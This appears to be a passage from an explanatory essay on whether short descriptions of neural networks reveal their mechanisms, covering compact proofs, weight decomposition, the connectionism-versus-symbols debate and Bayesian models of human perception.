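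Their remedy is to require that unimportant components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without ruining the output. The invented components fail this test because leaving some of them on for an input they weren't made for would ruin it. During training, an adversary searches for the combination that does the most damage. In effect, the description has to cover a large set of interventions as well as the network's ordinary behavior.

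The decomposition produced about 10,000 components in use, of which an average token needed 205. When only the components needed for each token were running, the model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the short description loses much of what the model learned late in training.

The evidence that the remaining parts are real is more encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to eight times as many components, the number it used barely changed, whereas comparable methods for activations used most of the extra capacity for ever narrower features. One component spans several attention heads and helps them attend to recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to those tokens, but removing other components of the same type did not.

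If the adversary searches long enough, it can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components that change the model's output drastically. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence between the model's output and the original was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit tiny stray effects that never matter in practice, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable. They also acknowledge that a short list of weights is only a stand-in for the short description of the computation that they want. Nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

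### Compressing a proof

One can also measure how much an explanation shortens a proof that a system works. This would distinguish the adding machines, because the carry rule shortens the proof only for the machine that carries. To prove that this machine gets all 10,000 sums right, an engineer can check its digit adder on 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, with and without an incoming carry) and then check how the columns connect. The table machine's entries are independent, so she has to check every one.

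Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. They then wrote programs that use this explanation to compute a guaranteed minimum for each network's accuracy. Because the guarantee has to hold for the actual weights, the programs must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out.

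| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The division into separate paths, and the irrelevance of word order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, with cruder estimates of the remainder | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs require more understanding of the network but guarantee less. The networks are all almost perfect, so the missing 30 percentage points in the third row measure how far the explanation falls short. Proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test of both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

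A proof of this kind has also helped with a real disagreement. Two groups studied the same kind of small network, trained to take two rearrangements of a set of objects and output the result of doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the network turns rearrangements into matrices and multiplies them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up and concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into families called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Both accounts fit a good deal of evidence, rather like the patterns that Jones and Brown see.

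Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The networks do contain the matrices, but the matrices act by shuffling a small set of fixed vectors. The main example for rearrangements of five objects uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A proof based on this explanation ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

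This is better evidence than a good fit to outputs, since all three explanations predict the right answers. It doesn't rule out the earlier explanations, because a cleverer prover might derive stronger guarantees from them, and more than half of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee even with the new explanation.

Nobody has a useful proof of this kind for a full language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to write such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. The method gives meaningful guarantees for some single layers, but none for a whole network, because errors can grow from layer to layer. If each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 3, an error of 0.01 may become 0.81 after four layers, not counting the errors those layers add. Real errors often cancel out,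 but a proof can't rely on this without a justification. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in networks with a single layer.

### Stand-ins that fail on new inputs

Description length is always relative to a set of data. Suppose people had only given the carrying machine sums whose units digits add up to less than ten. The shortest description of its answers would then be "add each column separately". This would leave out the carry mechanism that the machine had all along, so it would be right for all 5,500 sums of that kind and wrong for the other 4,500.

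*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that something similar happens when researchers simplify trained networks. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. An attention head selects which positions in the text to draw information from by comparing vectors for different positions. The researchers replaced these vectors with simpler ones, either by keeping only the few dimensions in which the vectors varied most or by clustering them and using each cluster's center. Interpretability researchers often use such simplifications to see what a network is doing.

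With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on patterns of nesting that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which made the head attend to exactly one earlier position, would have led the researcher to overestimate it. On brackets nested more deeply than any in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

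Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that predicted computer code, especially where a prediction depended on using one feature precisely. A simplification may drop dimensions with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar data because the network rarely needs those dimensions there. This is one reason to test a description on new inputs, and why Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect questions about what a system computes to generalization.

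This concern also applies to the newer methods. Bushnaq and colleagues give the difficulty of predicting a network's behavior on different data as one reason for decomposing weights instead of activations. But they report their decomposition's losses on an ordinary validation set, which tests it on new text rather than new kinds of text.

### Does training favor short mechanisms?

Short descriptions would be better evidence of mechanism if training tended to produce short mechanisms, and there is a good argument that it does. A machine can add two-digit numbers by looking up each sum in a table only because there are so few pairs. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no network has room to store all their sums, so a network that adds them reliably must be using some regularity in the form of a procedure far shorter than the table. Relatively few procedures that short give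 the right answers, so a short rule that predicts the network's outputs has a fair chance of resembling the procedure the network uses.

Training sometimes seems to move toward the shorter solution even after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. The networks that combine rearrangements first memorise their training examples and only much later get unseen cases right, which is called grokking. A common explanation is that training also penalises large weights, and a general procedure needs less total weight than memorised answers do.

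A network with small weights can still need a long description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the usual training loss corresponds to only one of the two terms in the total description length, L(data given model). Penalties on the size or number of weights are an imperfect substitute for the other term, the length of the model's own description. A tiny weight written to enough decimal places can hold a great deal of information, and in principle a single weight could encode an entire body of text.

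A short mechanism can also differ from the one people would write down. The machine that weighs beads doesn't carry, yet it is simpler than the machine that does. For the networks studied by Wu and colleagues, the shortest description of the outputs is "do one rearrangement, then the other", which includes nothing about vectors in four dimensions. The argument from simplicity gives us reason to expect *some* compact procedure inside a network that generalizes well, but it doesn't establish which vocabulary that procedure is compact in.

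Some parts of a network's mechanism may have no short description in any vocabulary. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up from one layer to the next. If so, a researcher could describe the main procedure correctly and still be unable to explain why the network carries it out so reliably.

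## Three positions on symbols in neural networks

If a network that generalizes well contains a compact procedure, that procedure may or may not be symbolic. Cognitive scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, when some began to model thought and language with neural networks, an approach they called connectionism. McCoy and colleagues distinguish implementationalists, eliminativists and limitivists.

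Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it is one internally. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), and the psychologist Gary Marcus defended it in the 1990s. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The other is a network in which a node labeled "A and B" excites a node labeled "A". The symbol A is literally part of the expression "A and B" on the tape, and the first machine responds to that part. The node labeled "A and B" has no meaningful parts, and erasing the labels would not change how the network runs.

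Only the tape machine is a symbol system in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. They require symbols to correspond to physical structures that cause the system's behavior. They accept that an engineer could build such a system out of network units, but then the network would only be the hardware, and psychologists could ignore it.

Eliminativists think that successful neural networks mean we can drop symbols from our theories of the mind. McCoy and colleagues associate this view with David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the revival of neural networks in psychology. In a 2010 paper, McClelland and others said that symbolic theories are occasionally useful but that they often mislead. Eliminativists still believe in representations. As Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, connectionists also say that states of a network stand for things in the world, so the dispute is about whether those states have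 symbolic structure.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed what McCoy and colleagues call limitivism. He argued that a symbolic model approximates a network as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball almost perfectly, but the exact laws are quantum laws about much smaller things. Similarly, a network's exact laws describe the activations of its units, and symbols are patterns of activation that approximately obey symbolic rules.

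### Adding -ed

The English past tense became the standard test case after Rumelhart and McClelland published a network that learned it in 1986. Most verbs add -ed, but some common ones are irregular, such as *sing* (*sang*) and *go* (*went*). The network received the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. It used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs, with no separate component for a rule or a list of exceptions. Partway through training it made mistakes like *comed*, as children do.

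All three camps can accept "add -ed" as a summary of what speakers do with regular verbs. They disagree about what else the rule describes.

| Position | What "add -ed" claims about the system | What to expect if someone replaces an inner *walk* with *jump* |
|---|---|---|
| Implementationalism | Some parts stand for the verb and the ending, and a process joins them, whatever the verb is. | *Jumped*, every time the process runs properly. |
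| Eliminativism | Nothing. The rule only describes the outputs. | There may be no separate *walk* to replace, so the rule makes no prediction. |
| Limitivism | Some patterns of activation behave almost as if they were a verb and an ending. | Usually *jumped*, with failures that depend on details of the patterns. |

The implementationalist claim is weaker than it may sound, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allow a system to follow a rule that isn't written down inside it. The carrying machine, for example, carries without storing the sentence "carry the one". They also say a symbol system could easily accommodate the idea that *went* is irregular only because the pattern of *walked* is more common. Rumelhart had suggested, as a radical idea, that a single process might produce both the rule and its exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that everyone agrees the same neurons do both, and that the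 question is whether the two differ at the level of representations.

Some evidence favors a network. Many exceptions are partly regular. *Keep* becomes *kept* and *sleep* becomes *slept*, with a changed vowel but the same final sound as *walked*. A theory with one rule and a list of exceptions can't explain that resemblance without adding more rules, whereas a network that learns from sounds can learn it along with other patterns. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), a blog post defending connectionism, counts the ability to learn graded patterns like this among the approach's main advantages.

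Other evidence favors a rule. In ice hockey, a player who hits an opponent with a raised stick has *high-sticked* him, not *high-stuck* him. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, who published a long critique of the past-tense network in 1988, explained that this verb comes from the noun *stick*. A noun has no irregular past tense, so speakers add -ed even though the verb sounds like *stick* in *stick to*. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, found the example telling in his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988). The example is a serious problem for a network that receives only the sound of a verb. A network that also received information about the verb's origin might learn to say *high-sticked*, so the example doesn't count against networks in general.

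Limitivists can accept both kinds of evidence. Smolensky describes each connection in a network as a soft constraint, which the others can outvote, so that only the whole set of constraints has consequences. Some invented numbers show how this could produce something close to a rule. Suppose that being a verb gives 3 points to adding -ed, ending in *-ing* gives 2 points to changing the vowel, and being the verb *sing* gives 4 more points to changing the vowel. *Walk* then favors -ed by 3 to 0, *sing* favors *sang* by 6 to 3, and the made-up verb *spling* favors *splinged* by 3 to 2. If the choice is noisy, the form that leads by d points might win with probability

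1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the amount of noise. When T is 0.5, the network produces *walked* and *sang* 99.8% of the time, but *splinged* only 88% of the time, with *splang* making up the rest. When T is 0.1, *splinged* wins more than 99.99% of the time. As the noise approaches zero, the network comes as close as we like to "add -ed, except for the listed verbs", although its workings are still a set of votes.

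Limitivism is named after limits of this kind. McCoy and colleagues mention vanishing noise and unlimited training, size or numerical precision as candidates, without choosing between them. This leaves the position somewhat underspecified, because the errors we should expect depend on which limit is meant. For example, if noise causes the errors, a larger but equally noisy network won't necessarily make fewer of them.

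Smolensky also thinks symbolic rules describe some mental processes better than others. The rule "add -ed" comes close to describing what a student of English does when consciously applying it from a textbook, but it describes only crudely the intuition of a native speaker who forms the past tense without thinking.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument concerns thoughts that seem to come in families. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language this way, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that nobody thinks this way either. They call this property systematicity, and their argument runs:

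1. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same is true of related thoughts in general.
2. This is no accident, so the structure of the mind should explain it.
3. The only good explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. They only cause one another.
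5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, unless the network merely implements a symbol system.

Some critics deny that people are so systematic. According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, adults who have just learned something new may agree with the systematic generalization only 70–90% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues add that people, like language models, are swayed by what they know about the world when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Fodor and Pylyshyn can attribute many such errors to limited memory and attention, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Their argument also requires only that people who can think "John loves the girl" can think "the girl loves John", not that they reason well with these thoughts. It's hard to imagine someone who could understand only one of the two sentences.

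A connectionist could accept the pattern but explain it by experience rather than by the mind's basic structure. A child might learn the symmetry from hearing a language in which most nouns that can come before a verb can also come after it. This explanation is incomplete, because Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data often fail to generalize systematically, and that changing the architecture alone doesn't solve the problem. Networks do better when their training includes practice at this kind of generalization. Experience can therefore produce some systematicity, but it's still unclear whether it does so by giving the network representations with parts.

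Having parts doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A symbol system could have a rule that applies only when "John" comes first. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that had met the word *hedgehog* only as the subject of sentences and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network might build its representations out of parts, but only for combinations it has seen. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation therefore needs the natural but additional assumption that the rules apply to every suitable arrangement of parts.

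The premise about networks is the weakest. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks. Smolensky replies that the argument works only against networks with one unit per concept or thought. In the networks he has in mind, a thought is a pattern over many units, and the pattern can have parts. In an example borrowed from Pylyshyn, he subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remaining pattern represents coffee and includes units for a brown liquid, a burnt smell and heat.

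Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that spreading a representation over many units doesn't in itself give it meaningful parts. The remainder in Smolensky's example does have a meaning, but it isn't a symbol in their sense, because the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in a can, and some features, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, belong to neither the coffee nor the cup alone. Smolensky thinks the coffee patterns are similar enough for the network to treat them much the same way.

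*Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the argument, describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. They lack an adequate theory of the mind if their networks can't explain systematic thought, and they lack an alternative to symbol systems if the networks explain it by implementing one. Smolensky proposes a middle option, in which the parts of thoughts are only approximately the same from one thought to the next. This would explain why thought is systematic and also where it falls short of being fully systematic.

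An eliminativist may reply that an approximately true description is still false, so we should stop talking about symbols in the head. Classical mechanics is also only approximate, but engineers still talk about forces because changing a force has very nearly the effect that the theory predicts. For the same reason, it seems reasonable to talk about symbols if changing a network's "coffee" pattern has very nearly the effect that changing a symbol would have. If it doesn't, we should stop talking about symbols, as the eliminativist says.

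### Rules that fit and rules that guide

English speakers apply the rule "add -ed" correctly long before they hear anyone state it, so it is unclear in what sense they follow it. In a 1970 paper, the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Behavior fits a rule when it conforms to the rule, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity. A rule guides behavior only when the person knows the rule and can state it.

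Quine worried that many different rules fit the same behavior. For example, *walked* ends in a "t" sound but *begged* in a "d" sound. Under one rule, speakers use "t" after voiceless consonants, which people make without vibrating their vocal cords. Another rule lists the English consonants that take "t". (Verbs that already end in "t" or "d", such as *want*, need a further rule.) Both rules fit every native verb, and most speakers can't state either, so by Quine's definition neither rule guides them. Quine asked what it could mean to say that one of the two was still the rule in the speaker's head.

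The linguist Noam Chomsky answered, in *Rules and Representations* (1980) and elsewhere, that this is normal in any science. Evidence is always compatible with more than one theory, but researchers can look for more of it, and they needn't rely only on what speakers say or can state. An example from the linguist Morris Halle shows how further evidence can help. English plurals follow a similar pattern, with an "s" sound after voiceless consonants, as in *cats*, and a "z" sound after voiced ones, as in *dogs*. The German final consonant in *Bach* is voiceless and doesn't occur in most English words, but people who pronounce it form the plural with "s". The voicing rule predicts this, whereas a list of English consonants wouldn't include the sound.

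Chomsky's answer addresses Quine's demand for evidence, but this evidence only helps to choose between rules. A network that responds to the features of sounds would probably treat the German consonant like "k", because the two share so many features, and so would also produce "s".

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a more exact account of what it takes to follow a rule without being able to state it. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), he imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of the language states the meaning of each sentence separately, in 100 axioms. Another has an axiom for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them, 21 in all. Both theories give the same meanings to all 100 sentences. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory if, for each name, a single state causes them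 to understand all ten sentences containing it, and likewise for each predicate. If such a speaker learned a new name from a few sentences, they should understand it in the rest. Damage to the state for a name should make them lose their understanding of all ten of its sentences together.

The two theories are related in the same way as the carrying machine and the table machine. Evans's condition for tacit knowledge requires a mechanism but doesn't specify where it is. This gives Quine a way to understand how a rule can do more than fit behavior even if nobody can state it.

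In a neural network, though, a common cause is easy to find. The past-tense network uses the same weights for every verb, so damaging almost any weight affects many verbs, both regular and irregular. To show that such a network tacitly knows "add -ed", a researcher would have to find a state whose removal takes the ending away from regular verbs but leaves their stems and the irregular verbs mostly intact.

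### What modern networks change

Psychologists inferred symbols in the mind from three abilities: combining familiar elements in new ways (compositionality), producing and understanding an apparently unlimited number of new sentences (productivity), and learning quickly from few examples. These abilities supported symbolic theories partly because neural networks seemed to lack them. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now show all three well enough that observing these abilities in people no longer favors symbols at the algorithmic level.

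For compositionality, they cite language models that can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and image generators that can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. But a misspelling or a change in capitalization can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. For productivity, they report that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2 had a syntactic structure not found in any sentence of its training data. Networks often fail on sequences much longer than those in training, but people also lose track of sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved."

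The case that neural networks can learn quickly is harder to make. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on that amount are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues therefore rely on what a network can learn after its main training. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. In meta-learning, researchers train a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. A network trained this way can learn a simple formal language from a few examples.

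Griffiths and colleagues still recommend keeping symbolic theories, but at Marr's computational level, as descriptions of the problems that people and networks solve. They do so because the networks that show these abilities learned from English, computer code, mathematics and artificial languages, all of which symbolic systems produced. An eliminativist might say that this concedes the whole dispute, because a grammar would then describe the language but not its speakers' mental processes. The grammar would still help explain a network's answers, which make more sense once we know what the network is approximating.

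The argument has a gap if the networks themselves have learned to process symbols. Their abilities count against the old inference only if they have those abilities *without* symbols inside. An implementationalist would expect any network with these abilities to contain symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never said that a network couldn't. Griffiths and colleagues accept this, and say that support for symbols at the algorithmic level will have to come either from new kinds of evidence or from showing that networks produce these behaviors by implementing symbolic systems. McCoy, who worked on both papers, has since argued, together with other colleagues, that experiments inside language models favor limitivism.

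*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues from AI's recent successes in mathematics that symbol systems are tools we use outside our heads, like written equations, and that we can learn to imitate them only imperfectly. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad performed at silver-medal level, working in the formal language Lean after people had translated the problems. A year later, a system that worked entirely in ordinary language reached gold-medal level. This is good evidence that a network can do without an external symbol system of that kind, but not evidence about what the network had learned to do internally.

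In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) challenge the argument by denying that networks have acquired human-like compositionality in the first place. They dispute the evidence from a meta-learning experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, which Griffiths and colleagues (Lake among them) cite. In each episode, a network sees a few phrases in an invented language with their translations into rows of colored dots, and then has to translate new phrases. Some words stand for colors and others for operations. In one episode, for instance, *fep* repeats the preceding item twice and *gazzer* repeats it three times. The words change their meanings from episode to episode, so the network can't just memorize a vocabulary.

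Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 test episodes used a combination of operations that had already appeared among the 100,000 training episodes, if we ignore which word names which operation. The network still had to work out what each word meant, but it may have recognized a familiar set of operations instead of combining operations in a new way. Its results on the other 21 episodes would be better evidence of compositionality than its average over all 200.

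They also ran every test question ten times. In the three worst episodes, the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In the worst, it confused *fep* with *gazzer*, apparently because the only example of *fep* also contained *gazzer*. These failures show that the network is unreliable, but they are the worst three of 200 episodes, and we would need to know how people do on the same episodes before calling the errors unlike human ones. Griffiths and colleagues note that people in such experiments also depart from the systematic answer, and that networks trained by meta-learning match the variety of human responses better than purely symbolic models do.

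Another of Lake and Baroni's findings is harder to excuse. In some longer phrases, the network grouped the words in a way they hadn't intended. The mistake would have been systematic if the network had made it every time, and for most color words it did. But for a few particular color words in the same positions, its answers didn't fit that grouping. This is like understanding "John loves the girl" but not "Peter loves the girl", which Fodor and Pylyshyn said we don't find in people. An exact symbol system shouldn't do this, because its rules depend on a word's position and not on which color it names. Limitivists would expect some errors of this kind, because they think the pattern for each word varies a little with its surroundings, and eliminativists would expect them too.

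## Cognitive models fitted to behaviour

Psychologists mostly have to test their models of people on behavior alone, much as Woydt and colleagues tested Lake and Baroni's network on its answers.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn set out two standards for such a model. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also gets from input to output by the same procedure. The carrying machine and the table machine are only weakly equivalent.

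Strong equivalence also requires the same basic operations. Suppose two computers run a program that checks whether two words match. One compares whole words in a single step, while the other goes letter by letter and stops at the first difference. They always give the same answer, but the second takes longer over *planet* and *planes* than over *planet* and *rocket*, so response times can show that their operations differ.

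Pylyshyn accepted response times as evidence but warned that they can reflect what people know as well as how their minds are built. In 1978, Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues asked people to memorize a map of an island and imagine a speck moving from one landmark to another. The farther apart the landmarks were, the longer people took, as if they were scanning an inner picture. Pylyshyn suggested that people knew longer journeys take longer and imagined the speck's movement accordingly. When people only had to judge the compass bearing of one landmark from another, distance did not affect their response times.

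### Anderson's argument

In *Arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson argued that behavior could not settle whether people think in pictures or in sentence-like propositions. A theory of either kind combines a representation with a process that works on it, and only the two together yield predictions. A theorist who changes the representation can therefore change the process to keep the predictions the same.

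Suppose one theory says that the mind stores images and that a process P transforms them. A rival theory stores lists of propositions instead. As long as some code f turns each image into its own list without losing anything, the rival can use the process

P* = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹,

which means: turn the list back into an image, transform the image, and turn the result into a list. The two theories then agree on every input, so no experiment that records only answers can separate them. This extends to mistakes. A machine that stores numbers in binary but converts them to decimal to add them will make the carrying machine's errors if its decimal carry sticks.

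One can object that this rival isn't much of an alternative, because it builds an image every time it does anything. Anderson's point still holds if a more direct process gives the same results without building an image, but the theorist then has to say what that process is and how long it takes. Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth replied to Anderson in 1979. Pylyshyn objected that a model can match a system's outputs without matching how the system produces them.

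Response times can rule out some models of mental rotation but not others. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object. Response times rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, by about a second for every 60 degrees. This rules out a propositional theory in which the mind stores the object's orientation as a number and replaces 0 with 120 in one step, because the response time would then not depend on the angle. The results are still compatible with a version that adds one degree at a time, since larger angles would take more steps.

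Lynn Cooper (1976) tested the in-between orientations more directly. She measured how fast each person mentally rotated a shape, then interrupted them mid-rotation with a test shape at the orientation their image should have reached. They responded about equally fast however far the rotation had gone. This is good evidence for the mechanistic claim that people pass through intermediate states, but it doesn't show whether those states are pictures or numbers.

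Errors can be just as informative. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978) found that many children who get subtraction wrong are consistently following a faulty procedure. A common one is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A child who does this answers 52 − 38 with 26, and we can predict that they will answer 71 − 46 with 35. Being able to predict such errors supports the claim that the child works column by column, though Anderson could still ask how the child represents the digits.

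Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological evidence. Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues (1989) trained a monkey to move a handle in a direction 90 degrees counterclockwise from a light. They recorded neurons in its motor cortex, each of which fires most for movement in one direction, and combined the neurons' firing into a single direction. Before the monkey moved, this direction rotated from the direction of the light to the direction of the movement, through the angles in between. The recordings locate the intermediate states in the motor cortex, which response times can't do. They don't establish that the movement depended on those states, because nobody changed the firing to see whether the monkey would move the handle in a different direction.

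### A Bayesian estimate and a fixed rule

Bayesian models raise Anderson's problem in a form that is easy to calculate. Suppose someone has to guess how far to the right of a screen's center a hidden target lies, in centimeters. From experience, they expect targets to be centered on 0 with a variance of 4. This is their prior. A blurry cue now puts the target at 6, with an error variance of 2. If both uncertainties follow the normal bell curve, Bayes' rule weights each number by one divided by its variance:

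(0 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 4.

Bayes' rule gives the prior a third of the weight and the cue two thirds. Someone who knows nothing about variance but follows the rule "take two thirds of what you see" also answers 4. Their answers will match Bayes' rule for every other position of the cue too, so more trials of this kind won't distinguish the two.

The Bayesian estimate and the fixed rule can give different answers if the experimenter changes the situation. Suppose the targets now cluster more tightly, with a variance of 1, while the cue stays as blurry as before. The Bayesian estimate becomes (6 × 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 2, but the fixed rule still gives 4. Researchers call this a transfer test because it checks whether people can apply what they know about one quantity in a combination they haven't practiced.

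Shifting only the average position of the targets makes a weak test. If the targets shift to center on 3 and keep their old variance of 4, the Bayesian estimate is 5. Someone who always adds a third of the recent average to two thirds of the cue would also answer 5, without needing to know how much the targets vary. Feedback also weakens the test, since people who see their errors can learn a new fraction by trial and error. The most informative experiments change the variance, withhold feedback, and look at people's first responses.

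### What people do in transfer tests

The best-known experiment, by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002), does part of this. According to Colombo and Seriès's *Bayes in the Brain*, people used touch, sight, or both to judge which of two ridges was taller. The experimenters used four levels of visual noise. They measured the variance of people's judgments with each sense alone and used it to predict the variance with both.

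If vision had a variance of 1 and touch a variance of 4, for example, the best policy would give vision 80% of the weight. If noise then raised vision's variance to 4, the best policy would weight the senses equally, for a combined variance of 2. Someone who still gave vision 80% would have a combined variance of 2.72. People came very close to the Bayesian prediction, so they weren't using one fixed weighting. But they might have had a different weighting for each level of noise. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian made this point in 2009, and Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, use it to argue that Bayesian behavior doesn't imply Bayesian mechanisms. Any mechanism that picks the right weights, such as a lookup table, will do as well as the Bayesian observer.

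Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert (2004) ran an experiment that made a lookup table harder to learn. People reached for a target without seeing their hand, whose position was shown by a cursor displaced to one side by about a centimeter on average. Halfway through the reach, the cursor appeared briefly, either sharp or blurred. People saw where they had ended up only on trials with a sharp cursor, so feedback could have taught them only how to weigh a sharp cursor against the usual displacement. Yet the blurrier the cursor was, the more they relied on the usual displacement. They may already have had a general habit of discounting blurry things, but they didn't learn the weightings for blurred cursors from their errors in the experiment.

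Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst (2004) tested whether learning in one task transferred to another. People normally assume that light comes from above, which is why the same shading can look like a bump one way up and a dent the other. The experimenters let people feel shapes whose shading implied light from a different direction. This shifted people's judgments of shape, and also their judgments of how light or dark a surface was, in a task they hadn't practiced. A rule that only linked shading to shape would not have affected the second task. The result suggests that one state, an assumption about the light, influences both judgments, much as Evans required a single state to underlie the understanding of every sentence that contains a particular name.

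Other results are less favorable. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova et al., 2020), people located hidden targets using clusters of dots. They first learned how two kinds of target were distributed, with clusters of low or medium spread. The experimenters then introduced clusters with a high spread. A Bayesian observer would trust these less than the medium ones from the start, but people didn't trust them significantly less. When the experimenters told another group how variable each kind of target was, that group relied less on the new clusters, but its weighting was still far from ideal.

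Costs and rewards offer another way to test transfer. In an example from Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, people sort bars into a short kind, averaging 10 cm, and a long kind, averaging 12 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If both kinds are equally common, the best cutoff is 11 cm. If short bars are three times as common, it moves to 11.55. If they are equally common but a correct "short" earns three times as much, it also moves to 11.55. Someone who has met only these situations can get by with a stored cutoff for each. When both changes apply together, the best cutoff is 12.10, which a Bayesian observer can work out without practice. (So can someone who just adds the two shifts.)

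Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), propose a larger design of this kind to test whether people's minds explicitly apply Bayes' rule. It combines four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast into 64 conditions. For people's confidence in what they have seen, they report that several comparisons favor a simpler model, in which confidence depends on the strength of the sensory evidence. They call these findings preliminary.

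### The dispute over Bayesian models

Matt Jones and Bradley Love started the best-known round of this dispute with *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They complained that much Bayesian research tried to explain behavior from rational principles alone, without psychological or neural processes, and compared this approach with behaviorism. In *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), Chater, Goodman and Griffiths denied that anyone held the extreme view that Jones and Love called Bayesian Fundamentalism.

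In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis worried mainly that modellers could choose their assumptions after seeing the data. In the hidden target example, a modeller could make an answer of 3 instead of 4 optimal by setting the prior variance to 2, or make an answer of 5 optimal by setting it to 10. Some Bayesian model fits any answer between 0 and 6, so finding one that fits tells us very little. Ernst and Banks avoided this problem by measuring the variances separately before predicting the combination.

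In their reply the same year, Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget distinguished the Bayesian framework from the models built with it. An experiment can refute a particular model, but the framework is a way of asking why behaviour makes sense, usually at Marr's computational level. This fairly answers the charge that Bayesian models can't be tested. It also means that a model's good fit to behaviour doesn't support a mechanism unless the modeller adds one to the model.

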